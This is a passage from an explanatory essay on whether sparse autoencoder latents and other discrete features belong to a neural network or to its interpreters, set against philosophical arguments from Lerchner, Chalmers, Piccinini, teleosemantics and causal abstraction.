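Tiling could also prevent an SAE from finding other features. Suppose hue is present in 10 per cent of activations and 16 latents already cover it. In the circle example, a 17th latent would lower the average loss by 0.00014. A latent for a separate concept of the same length, present in one activation in 10,000, would lower it by at most 0.0001. Dividing hue more finely would therefore reduce the loss more than finding the rare concept. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, the most common feature was a manifold on which the loss fell very slowly as latents were added, and every other feature was either present or absent. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

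It is uncertain whether this happens in practice. If thousands of latents tiled one curve, many would point in almost the same direction as a neighbour. Michaud and colleagues examined published SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 and found few such pairs. In one SAE, most of the closest pairs they checked included a latent that never activated. Pairs were more common in the image classifier InceptionV1, but those pairs may be duplicates.

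### Does a larger dictionary find the same features?

When an SAE's dictionary is made larger, several more specific latents often replace a general one, which is called feature splitting. If SAEs found a fixed set of units, a larger dictionary would add the missing ones and leave the rest unchanged. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested for a fixed set in two ways in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They moved latents between SAEs of different sizes and showed that the smaller SAEs were incomplete. They also trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, and found that many latents of a large SAE could be broken down into combinations of latents from a smaller one.

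Splitting can also leave a general latent with odd exceptions. An SAE may have one latent for words that start with L and another for "lion". If the direction for "lion" also includes the part for the initial letter, the SAE can describe "lion" with one latent instead of two. The general latent then stays off for "lion" and activates only for words that start with L and have no latent of their own. This exception comes from training the SAE to use few latents, and the model itself may treat "lion" like any other word that starts with L.

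### Does a second run find the same features?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the dictionary size fixed and changed only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize overall similarity, once by reading direction and once by writing direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

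Two SAEs trained on one layer of Pythia, a language model with 160 million parameters, shared 42 per cent of their roughly 32,000 latents. On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared 30 per cent. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents appeared in no other run. Longer training raised the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active latents lowered it.

Many of the unshared latents had good labels. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while the latent paired with it in the other run activated on single characters or short strings inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides activation space in a useful way but does not list the features that the model truly uses.

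Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs on GPT-2 were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that such earlier work used smaller dictionaries and a ReLU with a penalty, and they also found the ReLU design more stable than TopK.

The best evidence that the latents are in the model comes from Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They looked for each latent of one SAE in the 95 others. A latent counted as found in another SAE if some latent there had a writing direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, a latent reappeared in about three-quarters of the other SAEs. About 52 per cent of the latents, which they call stable, reappeared in nearly all of them, and another 10 per cent, which they call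 unstable, reappeared in almost none. They repeated the test with other designs.

| design | latents on at once | variation reproduced | stable | unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Even when two designs of the tool reproduce the activations about equally well, the share of features that are stable differs by 10 to 15 percentage points, so part of the instability must come from the tool.

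The unstable latents also mattered less. They activated less than half as often as the stable ones, and their labels more often mentioned fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make up for the difference in frequency, but removing the stable ones still damaged the model's predictions far more. The share of stable latents fell sharply when they trained SAEs on the GPT-2 with random weights, so recurrence, unlike a good label, depends on something the model learned.

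But recurrence at this threshold doesn't show that the model fixes a latent's exact position. A cosine of 0.7 allows two directions to be about 45 degrees apart. In the circle example, however much one set of eight directions is rotated, each direction stays within 22.5 degrees of the nearest one in the other set. The two sets would therefore always match completely, and an arbitrary division of the circle would count as stable.

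Latents that fail to recur can also reflect something real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents from different runs lay largely in the same subspace, as if each run had represented that subspace with different directions. They reproduced the effect in artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2 the shared subspace is much larger than a plane. By one measure it has about 60 per cent as many dimensions as the activations, so it can't correspond to a single property such as hue.

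### Recovering whole curves instead of pieces

If an SAE has broken a curve into pieces, researchers can try to put them back together. Bhalla and colleagues did this with an Ising model, a tool from physics. They used it to estimate how strongly two latents tend to activate together, or to exclude each other, after accounting for the other latents. Both patterns indicate a group, because latents that each cover a different part of a curve exclude each other, while latents that jointly span it activate together. On Llama's activations, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group that nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues regard regrouping as a workaround, since it depends on how cleanly the SAE divided the curve.

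Fel and colleagues change the dictionary with a block-sparse featurizer, which groups directions into small blocks, keeps the k blocks with the greatest length, and uses every direction in each chosen block. One block of two perpendicular directions can represent the circle without loss. If those directions rotate within their plane, the block's two numbers z₁ and z₂ change, but its length, √(z₁² + z₂²), stays at 1, so the arbitrary position of the "colours" no longer matters. The length shows whether hue is present, which may be discrete, and the position inside the block shows which hue it is, which stays continuous.

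On artificial data made by adding up known curves and surfaces, single blocks reproduced 93 to 97 per cent of the variation in each curve or surface, compared with about 53 per cent for single latents of a TopK SAE. Fel and colleagues then applied the method to vision models. Earlier researchers had found curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1 and treated them as separate detectors. According to Fel and colleagues, those neurons all read from a single continuous manifold of curves, so the apparent categories were samples from a continuum. In DINOv3, another vision model, they found manifolds for shadows and lighting.

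*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a similar method that uses groups of four directions. On an artificial circle, sphere and helix, ordinary SAEs used different latents for different regions of each shape, while a single group responded across the whole shape. Properties represented in real models may need larger groups. In GPT-2, it took 14 dimensions to account for 90 per cent of the variation in activations for a controlled set of prompts about time, and 33 for prompts about places.

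A separate group, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), tested the block-sparse featurizer in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, using artificial activations built from 128 known features, half of them straight lines and half curved. On average, a single block reproduced 77 per cent of the variation in a feature, while a single latent of an SAE of equal size reproduced 36 per cent. Regrouping the SAE's latents afterwards raised its score to as much as 65 per cent. When some features tended to occur together, the best regrouped score fell to 59 per cent, but the blocks' score did not change.

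The blocks still split some features. In ten runs with different seeds, each feature was captured by a single block in at least one run, but in other runs many of the curved features were split between two blocks. This happened even with exactly as many blocks as features. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the splitting by making overlapping blocks compete during training, which raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77 to 90 per cent.

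The size of the blocks matters too. Every block had three dimensions, and some combined up to three unrelated straight features. Attempts to train with blocks of mixed sizes failed. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that most of the features they tested in the vision models DINOv3 and CLIP were spread over several blocks. When block methods work, they avoid dividing a curve arbitrarily, but they don't yet give a reliable count of a model's features.

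### What would show that a discrete feature belongs to the model?

One sign that the features are in the model would be a natural stopping point in the number of latents, as in the example of the seven separate days. That number must also differ from what the dimensions alone would produce. For example, Michaud and colleagues' SAEs settled on four latents for a circle, but these marked the ends of two axes and didn't correspond to any gaps in the data.

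The latents should also point the same way in every run and in SAEs of different designs. The seed experiments compare runs of one design, so they would not reveal a bias that all the runs share. A stricter threshold than 0.7 would help rule out rotated tilings, and a model with random weights should fail the test.

A gap in the activations would be more direct evidence. Researchers can measure how far each activation lies along a latent's reading direction, before the ReLU or TopK rule sets anything to 0. If the property is discrete, the measurements should form two groups with few values in between. Paulo and Belrose found two distinct groups of similarity scores between latents from different runs, but those scores don't show whether the activations have a gap.

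How the model responds to changes in its activations is also evidence. Steering along a direction changes the model's behaviour, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that mixing two SAE directions weakens their effect slightly more than mixing random ones. But a change in behaviour doesn't show that a feature is discrete, since pushing an activation in any direction around the circle would also change the hue. A discrete feature should have a stable region for each of its values. Llama passes smoothly from Wednesday to Thursday, which is evidence against sharp borders between days, even though text names only seven.

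Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" and "sometimes", would make a good test. Two of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had latents for them with a similarity of 0.97, far above the threshold, which is good evidence that the model represents frequency in some way that doesn't depend on the seed. But the model could either treat the adverbs as one kind of word or place them along a scale from "never" to "always". Researchers could find out which by moving an activation step by step from "sometimes" to "often" and measuring where the output changes.

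## Does a category need an outside interpreter?

Suppose researchers moved an activation from "sometimes" to "often" and found a sharp jump in the output. They would probably conclude that the model has two categories. Lerchner would object that the division still needs what he calls a mapmaker, an experiencing agent outside the model. He argues mainly against the theory that running the right computation is enough for consciousness. But if he is right about computation in general, no measurement of a network could show that its categories belong to the network rather than to the people interpreting it.

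### Lerchner's argument, step by step

Lerchner starts from the standard definition of what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. Let p be a physical state, such as the voltages in a circuit at one moment, and p′ the state that follows from it by the laws of physics. Let A be a state of the abstract computation, and A′ the state that its rules prescribe next. The system carries out the computation if there is a mapping f for which

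f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′.

An inverter, for example, is a circuit that turns a high voltage into a low one and a low voltage into a high one. The mapping f could assign 1 to voltages near 5 and 0 to voltages near 0. Under f, the physical step from 5 volts to 0 volts then corresponds to the logical step from 1 to 0.

To this definition Lerchner adds four claims:

- Abstract states are concepts. An agent forms the concept "red" by experiencing many red things and extracting what they have in common, so the concept exists only in an agent that has experiences.
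- Physics can make a system settle into stable states, which he calls discretisation.
- Assigning those stable states to a finite set of symbols, such as 0 and 1, is a separate act, which he calls alphabetisation. The mapping f is this assignment, and only the mapmaker can supply it.
- Computation therefore presupposes an experiencing agent and can't be what produces one.

He applies the argument to neural networks. He accepts that a clustering program can find the centre of a group of data points without labels, but argues that the group is only a dense region in a vector space unless an agent's experience of red connects its members. He also says that computing with continuous vectors does not exempt networks from the argument, because each number in a vector is a floating-point number, a discrete symbol from a finite alphabet that people defined.

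Floating-point numbers are discrete, but the fine grid they form doesn't itself group states into categories such as "cat". Engineers often convert a trained network from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. This reduces the possible bit patterns for each number from about 4 billion to 65,536, yet the network's answers usually change very little.

Lerchner's example of two voltages is more relevant to how states become grouped. He says that a change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event but makes no difference to the computation, because the mapmaker has assigned both voltages to the same symbol. We can check this with a simple model of an inverter:

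output = 5 / (1 + e^(10(input − 2.5))).

Suppose the output of one inverter feeds into another. Raising the first input from 2.0 to 2.1 volts then changes the final output by less than a billionth of a volt. Raising it from 2.45 to 2.55 changes the final output by almost 5 volts. The circuit merges 2.0 with 2.1 and separates 2.45 from 2.55. People designed it to do this, but it does so whether or not anyone interprets the voltages.

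If this is only discretisation, as Lerchner could reply, then the voltages are already in two groups before alphabetisation begins, and the mapmaker only has to say what the groups stand for.

### One voltage sequence, several readings

Lerchner's main example is a device that steps through a fixed sequence of stable voltages. Depending on how a reader maps the voltages to symbols, the sequence can be a melody, the same melody played backward, a stream of market prices, or noise. He concludes that nothing in the voltages favours one set of symbols over another.

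These readings require different kinds of change, however. Suppose the device steps through levels 1, 1, 2 and 3, which stand for the notes C, C, D and E. To read prices instead, we only have to rename the levels, so that level 1 stands for 100 dollars. To read noise, Lerchner says, we have to define the symbols with a different granularity, for example by splitting level 1 according to its tiny fluctuations. To read the melody backward, we need E, D, C, C. A fixed key can't produce this sequence, because it would have to map level 1 to both E and D, so the reader must also use the time at which each level occurs.

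The example combines four questions that are easier to answer separately:

- Which states count as the same?
- How finely does the division go?
- What are the groups called?
- What do the groups mean, in the sense of what they are about?

Reading prices instead of notes changes only the names and the meaning. Almost everyone accepts that the reader chooses the names. A programmer can swap "cat" and "dog" in the list from which an image classifier prints its answers without changing any activation in the network. People disagree about whether the reader also chooses the groups.

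### Rocks, walls and what would have happened

Two well-known arguments try to show that a category needs an outside interpreter. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. For example, a machine might alternate between states A and B each minute for seven minutes. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so over the same period it passes through seven different states, one for each minute. If we define A as the rock's first, third, fifth or seventh state and B as its second, fourth or sixth, then the rock also alternates between A and B.

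In 1990, John Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind his desk, suggesting that some pattern in its molecules' movements has the same structure as the word-processing program WordStar. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, place Lerchner in this tradition and extend it with Bishop's earlier argument about consciousness. If the right computation were enough for consciousness, and any object could carry out any computation under some mapping, then rocks would be conscious. They regard this as a reason to reject the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness.

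David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a mapping must also match what the system would do in other circumstances. Putnam's mapping covers only the seven states the rock passed through, not what the rock would have done if it had started in state B or received an input.

Chalmers found that this condition was still too weak for machines without inputs, because an object with a reliable clock and a dial can meet it for any such machine. He therefore also required the parts of a computational state to correspond to separate parts of the physical system. For example, a program with ten components, each on or off, has 1,024 possible states. A system that runs it needs ten matching parts, and each of the 1,024 combinations has to lead to the right next state.

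These conditions rule out the rock, but Chalmers accepts that a system can still carry out several computations at once, since a coarse description and a finer one may both be right about what would happen. His reply limits which states we can group together but leaves some choice about how finely to divide them. It does not address what the groups are called or what they mean.

The reply also shows why Lerchner's device is an easy case for his argument. The device takes no input and steps through one fixed sequence, so a key only has to fit that sequence. For a trained classifier, a key has to fit its different responses to millions of possible images. Researchers can also change the classifier's internal states, as they do in activation patching, to test how it behaves in states that no image produced.

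### Do mechanisms fix their own digits?

Bishop and Nasuto think the choice of interpretation remains even in a simple logic gate. They use an example from earlier work by Spencer and colleagues.

| input 1 | input 2 | output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V |

Suppose a logic gate outputs 5 volts when both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts stands for "true", the gate computes AND. If 0 volts stands for "true", the same gate computes OR, because its output is true when at least one input is true. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that what a gate computes depends on how an observer maps voltages to truth values. They add that more complex systems allow fewer consistent mappings, though in their view some choice always remains.

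However, both readings divide the voltages in the same place, between those near 0 and those near 5. They differ only in which group is called "true". The example therefore shows that the names depend on an observer, but not that the groups do.

In 2001, the philosopher Oron Shagrir described a harder case, a gate with three voltage ranges. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and in the middle range otherwise. If we group the middle range with the low one, the gate computes AND, because only two high inputs give a high output. If we group it with the high range, the gate computes OR. Both groupings correctly describe everything the gate would do, so Chalmers' conditions don't rule out either one.

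One way to decide is to use Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account of computation. He defines a computing system as a mechanism whose function is to manipulate digits, which are states that the mechanism's own components distinguish. Digits don't have to represent anything. In Shagrir's case, the number of digits depends on what the gate is connected to. If the next component responds to a middle voltage exactly as it does to a low one, the mechanism as a whole has two digits there and uses the gate for AND. If the component responds differently to low, middle and high voltages, there are three digits.

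In a neural network, the later layers serve as the next component, so a stable region is a reasonable candidate for a digit on Piccinini's account. He would also require that using such states be a function of the network, and an output that stays nearly constant across a region doesn't show this by itself.

Lerchner replies that Piccinini's account still relies on a hidden mapmaker. He accepts that mechanisms have stable states but says that an outside interpreter must always sort them into a specific finite alphabet. He doesn't explain what the interpreter adds when a component already responds to two voltages in the same way and to a third differently. If the interpreter adds meaning, Piccinini can agree, because his account doesn't require digits to have meaning.

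Mechanists such as David Kaplan and Carl Craver require a computational model's parts to correspond to parts of the mechanism it explains. Bishop and Nasuto accept that this improves the description, but they argue that a good description still isn't a property of the thing described. Someone has to choose where the system ends, what counts as an input, and which physical changes count as steps.

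The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff makes a similar distinction. In *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, he considers it legitimate to study a brain with computational models but problematic to claim that the brain literally computes. In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, he repeats his charge that Egan, another philosopher, confuses the computational model with the system it describes. Egan denies this. Kirchhoff makes a related criticism of Piccinini.

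A two-state model of the inverter is an idealisation, because no real voltage is exactly 0 or 5, but it still describes a real difference. Engineers can measure the difference between a billionth of a volt and nearly 5 volts whichever model they prefer. As with activation plateaus, their choice of model matters more when the response is gradual.

Bishop and Nasuto quote Ryota Kanai's summary of the mechanist view: "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." They agree that voltages affect other voltages whether or not anyone labels them. But they object that Kanai makes consciousness depend on having "the right" causal organisation, which is a type that many different systems could share. They argue that types are abstract, so someone still has to decide which systems belong to the type.

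This objection conflates two kinds of grouping. We decide which locks count as the same model, but the lock itself determines which keys open it. Similarly, people may have to decide whether two networks carry out the same computation, while each network's later layers determine which of its own states have the same effect. Bishop and Nasuto's objection would also count against their own view that consciousness depends on metabolism, because metabolism is also a type, shared by bacteria and whales.

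### From groups to meanings

A mechanism could group its states without the groups being about anything. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad compared a system whose symbols are defined only by other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads to more symbols.

Harnad's solution was to connect basic symbols to the world through category detectors. These detectors learn from their mistakes which features distinguish, for example, horses from other animals. A system that can detect horses and stripes can then work out what "zebra" means from the description "a horse with stripes". Harnad suggested neural networks as a natural way to build the detectors. On his account, learning forms the categories, and how fine they are depends on which similar things a detector has to tell apart. The names are arbitrary, and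 a basic symbol is about whatever its detector picks out.

Lerchner agrees that a robot with sensors and motors can connect its symbols to things in the world, which solves what he calls the referential side of the problem. But he denies that this connection produces experience. Connecting a weather model to live instruments doesn't turn it into the atmosphere, and a robot's controller likewise receives only numbers. A converter produces those numbers from a sensor's voltage, using a scale that people calibrated.

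The converter limits how finely the robot can distinguish its inputs, but the detector sorts camera images into cats and dogs. If reference doesn't require experience, a robot could have a group of states that refers to cats without anyone having experienced those states as cats. Lerchner would still deny that the robot has the concept of a cat, but the disagreement would then be about one kind of meaning, not whether the category exists.

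Language models are a harder case for Harnad's account. A model trained only on text is much like the person with the Chinese dictionary. Its later layers might divide its states into groups that the network itself uses, but what the groups refer to would depend on the people who wrote the text and had seen the things they wrote about.

Teleosemantics is another account of meaning, based on use and history. Ruth Millikan developed an early version in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). In the usual example, a frog's nerve cell fires when a small dark object moves past, making the frog snap its tongue. On this view, the firing is about food even if no one interprets it, because frogs inherited the arrangement from ancestors that it helped to feed.

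Training could give a network a similar history. If a set of weights persisted because it reduced errors on pictures of cats, the activity it produces might be about cats. People chose the pictures and the errors to reduce, but they also breed dogs to herd sheep, and a sheepdog's responses can be about sheep without the breeder interpreting them.

A system's history doesn't always determine how specific a meaning is. The frog snaps at small dark pellets as readily as at flies, and its ancestors' success is consistent with its signal meaning either "fly" or "small dark moving thing". If every cat in a training set is indoors, the training history is consistent with both "cat" and "indoor cat". Researchers can test which pictures activate a unit, but they need a theory of meaning to say whether a response to an empty sofa is a mistake.

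Teleosemantics also separates meaning from grouping. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce the same weights as a trained network. The two networks would group their states identically and give the same answers. On this account, however, the random network's states would have no meaning because they have no history of use. Donald Davidson's 1987 thought experiment, in which lightning in a swamp creates an exact copy of a person, raises the same issue for minds.

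Bishop and Nasuto consider a similar use of history by the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski, who bases a mechanism's computational description on natural selection. They accept that evolution narrows down the possible descriptions, but they say that selection favours mechanisms that help an organism survive and doesn't determine a unique computation, as the AND/OR gate shows.

To test this, suppose the frog has two detectors, one for dark objects and one for movement, and a gate that makes it snap only when both give a high voltage. If high means "true", the gate computes AND, and the frog snaps if the object is dark and moving. If low means "true", the gate computes OR, and the frog stays still if the object is not dark or not moving. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour and differ only in which voltage is called "true". Selection can fix what the frog responds to without determining whether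 the gate computes AND or OR.

Bishop and Nasuto's other example shows more clearly that use matters. The same program that plays chess against a person could control a strip of coloured lights in an artwork, with each lamp representing a square on the board. They conclude that there is no fact about what the program is doing apart from the human practices around it. A defender of teleosemantics would agree that use helps determine meaning, but would count the history of an evolved or trained system as a kind of use that needs no interpreter.

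Lerchner also objects that what symbols mean has no effect on the machine. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and it would do the same if its symbols referred to nothing. But a frog's tongue also moves because of electrical and chemical changes, whatever its nerve cells represent. Fred Dretske's answer in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) was to separate what triggers a movement from what explains why the system is wired to make it. In the frog, a voltage triggers the movement, while the fact that the cell's firing used to indicate food helps explain the wiring.

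The accounts give the following answers to the four questions.

| account | which states are grouped | how finely | names | meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lerchner | the mapmaker decides | the mapmaker decides | the mapmaker decides | comes from the mapmaker's experience |
| Chalmers | causal structure sets limits | several levels may fit | not addressed | not addressed |
| Piccinini | components distinguish them | connected components decide | arbitrary | not needed for computation |
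| Harnad | learned detectors sort them | depends on what must be told apart | arbitrary | what the detectors pick out |
| teleosemantics | depends on how the system uses them | depends on which differences affected success | arbitrary | comes from the history of use |

### Does having a concept require experience?

Lerchner can give one answer to all four questions because he thinks that symbols stand for concepts and that concepts consist of experience. Alex Bogdan challenges the claim about concepts in a response to the paper. *Computation Enables Action: Exploding the Simulation Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his objection that Lerchner "treats genuine concept possession as if it must already presuppose phenomenal consciousness". Bogdan says this risks settling the issue by definition.

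If a concept has to be something an agent experiences, we can't say that a network lacks concepts until we know that it lacks experience, so the claim that it lacks concepts can't help show that it isn't conscious. If having a concept means being able to group things and use the grouping in thought or action, experiments on networks are relevant, but Lerchner needs a separate argument that this ability requires experience.

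Philosophers disagree about what having a concept requires. In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Nicholas Shea replies to critics and allows that many important features of human conceptual thinking may not be necessary for having concepts. He also asks, but does not answer, whether a language model that has learned how similar colours are to one another has a representation of colour in which it could run simulations.

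Lerchner's conclusion also doesn't follow from his premises. Even if only a conscious being can describe a process as a computation, the process may not depend on the describer. Biologists need concepts to describe digestion, but a cow can digest grass whether or not anyone describes it. And if a computer does need a mapmaker, its engineers can fill that role, so the requirement alone doesn't establish whether the computer has experiences.

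Lerchner accepts that an artificial system could be conscious because of its physical makeup. His premises support, at most, the claim that calling something a computation doesn't explain why it is conscious. This is much weaker than claiming that a network's states fall into groups only when someone interprets them.

The LessWrong post instead asks why an artificial system couldn't form concepts too, since Lerchner describes concept formation as an active physical process that uses energy. It also argues that robots are a counterexample to Lerchner's view because they act on the world through their symbols. That argument misses his point, because he accepts that a robot's voltages can close its gripper and denies only that their meaning helps to close it.

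*The Structural Conditions of the Mapmaker* (2026) accepts Lerchner's argument in full and adds that a mapmaker must be a self-producing system, such as a living cell. Bishop and Nasuto also emphasise self-maintenance. They argue that hunger matters to an animal because its survival depends on food, whereas nothing is at stake for an ordinary robot. This may be a good reason to think that things can matter only to living systems, but it doesn't show that only living systems can group states, since the inverter merges 2.0 and 2.1 volts with nothing at stake.

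### How a brain might make the division

If every division of continuous states required an experiencing agent, that agent's brain would need another agent to divide its own states, and so on without end. Lerchner avoids this regress by treating the agent, which he calls the mapmaker, as the whole organism. He says the limits of an organism's metabolism filter a continuous environment into discrete states, so the organism doesn't choose where to make the divisions.

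This answer allows a physical process to make divisions without an earlier interpreter, so Lerchner has to explain why metabolism can do this and training can't. He could again appeal to experience, but that would bring back Bogdan's objection.

Yang (2026), in *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation*, proposes in more detail how a brain could divide its states. In this proposal, one kind of processing uses continuous patterns of activity for perception and movement, and another uses discrete symbols for language, planning and logic. A many-to-one mapping assigns a neighbourhood of continuous states to one symbol. A looser mapping in the other direction turns symbols back into continuous activity, as when someone imagines an apple.

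Arithmetic illustrates the difference. Someone who estimates 3.2 + 4.9 by feel will give answers scattered around 8.1, with more scatter for larger numbers. Someone who calculates it may forget to carry and get 7.1, or lose the decimal point and get 81. Yang argues that such calculation errors come from steps that operate on discrete symbols, because they depend on which step went wrong and not on how large the numbers are.

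In Yang's account, the brain itself carries out the mapping, so no outside reader has to supply it. Activity in one area drives a second area, whose connections pull its activity towards one of several stable patterns, called attractors. Similar inputs lead to the same attractor, and inputs from different categories lead to clearly separate ones. Yang identifies a symbol with such an attractor. What Lerchner calls discretisation therefore does much of what he attributes only to alphabetisation.

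To explain how finely the brain divides things, Yang proposes that a pattern becomes a symbol only if it affects outcomes and helps build larger thoughts. People would therefore form symbols for foods and predators but not for random changes in background noise. Like teleosemantics, this account explains a category by what it is used for.

Lerchner might see Yang's proposal as support for his own view, because Yang links the translation to conscious access, the state in which a person can report something and reason about it. But Yang uses the translation to explain access, without assuming that an experiencing agent performs it. He deliberately doesn't address why any of this feels like something.

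The proposal is still largely untested. Yang predicts that when people consciously notice a stimulus, brain activity for members of the same category will become more alike, while activity for different categories will stay distinct or move further apart. The change should be weaker when people fail to report the same stimulus. Experiments confirming this would show that brains form discrete groups when people report what they perceive, but they would not show that forming such groups requires conscious experience.

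Yang's definition of a symbol is also stricter than the tests researchers usually apply to networks. A symbol must be one of a set of discrete states, play the same role regardless of how strong the input is or which sense it came through, and be able to fill different places in a larger structure. As evidence that brains meet the requirement about the senses, he cites a cell in one patient's brain that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to her written and spoken name.

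Some artificial networks come close to this. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues reported that the image-and-text network CLIP had a unit that responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. To test for the remaining condition in a language model, researchers could take the model's state for "dog" in "the dog chased the cat", replace the state for "cat" with it, and check whether the model continues as if the dog had been chased.

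## Can causal tests pick out one set of categories?

The proposed test with "dog" and "cat" starts from categories that researchers already have in mind. We could instead look for ways of dividing a system's states that fit how those states change. If only one division fit, we would not have to choose the categories ourselves.

### Partitions that fit the dynamics

A partition is closed if the part the system is in now determines which part it will be in next. A steeper version of the earlier attractor example replaces x with tanh(3x) and has attractors near 0.995 and −0.995. Dividing the states at 0 gives a closed partition, because positive states stay positive and negative states stay negative. The state 0 never moves, so it can go in either part.

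Dividing at 0.5 does not give a closed partition. Both 0.4 and −0.4 start below 0.5, but 0.4 moves to 0.83 and −0.4 moves to −0.83. We could repair the partition by splitting the states below 0.5 by how many steps they take to cross it. States between about 0.18 and 0.5 take one step, states between about 0.06 and 0.18 take two, and so on. The repaired partition has infinitely many parts, including one for the states that never cross.

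Closure therefore rules out some partitions but leaves many others. A partition that puts every state in a single part is closed, since no state can leave that part, and so is one that gives each state its own part. Swapping the names "positive" and "negative" doesn't affect closure.

Some closed partitions also look nothing like categories. Suppose we colour the states from 0.18 to 0.30 red and those from 0.30 to 0.50 blue. The rule moves the red states to between 0.50 and 0.72 and the blue states to between 0.72 and 0.91, so we colour those ranges red and blue as well. We continue in both directions and colour all the remaining states blue. Red states then always move to red states and blue states to blue states, but the colours alternate in ever thinner stripes towards 0 and 0.995.

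We can narrow the choice by naming an output that the partition has to predict. The dynamics then determine a single coarsest closed partition, which groups two states if they will give the same outputs at every step from now on. If the output is whether x is positive, this is the division at 0. If the output is whether x is above 0.5, it is the partition with infinitely many parts.

### A criterion for physical computation

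In July 2026, Dehghani (2026), in *Autonomous Physical Computation*, proposed conditions that would exclude the stripes. Let F be the rule by which a physical state x changes, let Π assign each state to its part, and let G be a rule for moving between parts. The system carries out G if

Π(F(x)) = G(Π(x)).

Moving the state and then finding its part must give the same result as finding the part and then applying G. This is the condition for a closed partition, and Dehghani calls it "transition preservation".

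Real systems are noisy, so he also requires the gaps between parts to be more than twice as wide as the uncertainty in the state, and each step to have a high probability of reaching the right part. The stripes fail because they eventually become thinner than any fixed amount of noise. The division at 0 can pass if we leave out a narrow band of states around 0, and a single part still passes.

Dehghani uses the word "closure" only if a state inside the system also selects the next operation. He applied his criteria to a droplet bouncing on a vibrating liquid bath. Each bounce makes waves that fade slowly, and their slope pushes the droplet sideways, so its recent path affects where it goes next. In a 2016 experiment, Perrard, Fort and Couder shifted the bounces by half a cycle relative to the waves. This reversed the push, and the droplet briefly retraced its path while its new waves cancelled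 the old ones.

The bath thus holds a memory that steers the droplet, and the droplet's own motion can erase it. Dehghani still concludes that the droplet is not an autonomous computer, because the experiment did not identify separate, reliable groups of states and because the experimenters imposed the shift from outside. To fix the second problem, he suggests adding a detector that triggers the shift when the wave energy passes a threshold.

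Requiring a system to select its own operations excludes cases where an experimenter selects some of them, but it hardly narrows the choice of partition. Even a controller that only alternates between two operations meets the requirement. Dehghani also says that his framework is not a procedure for discovering the right abstraction, so someone has to propose a partition before anyone can test it.

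### Predicting what a change will do

A closed partition describes how a system behaves when nobody disturbs it. Causal abstraction is stricter because the simpler model must also predict what happens when researchers change the system. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use causal abstraction to define what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm.

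Their main example is a task with two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one matches. A simple algorithm for this task checks whether each pair matches, then checks whether the two results agree.

Geiger and colleagues describe both the algorithm and the network as causal models, which are sets of variables with rules for calculating each variable from others. An intervention replaces one variable's rule with a fixed value. In an interchange intervention, that value comes from running the same model on a different input, as in activation patching.

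Suppose both pairs match in one input, so the answer is "yes", while in another input the first pair doesn't match. If we copy the result for the first pair from the second run into the first, the algorithm's answer changes to "no". For the algorithm to be a causal abstraction of the network, copying the corresponding part of the network's state must change its answer in the same way. In general,

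τ(network's state after intervention i) = algorithm's state after intervention ω(i),

where τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm and ω translates interventions. The equation must hold for every intervention that ω covers.

In a network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, two neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) for inputs x₁ and x₂. Both neurons are 0 if the inputs match, and exactly one is positive if they don't. The neurons' values vary continuously, but τ sorts them into two categories, "same" and "different".

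### Searching for a variable in a trained network

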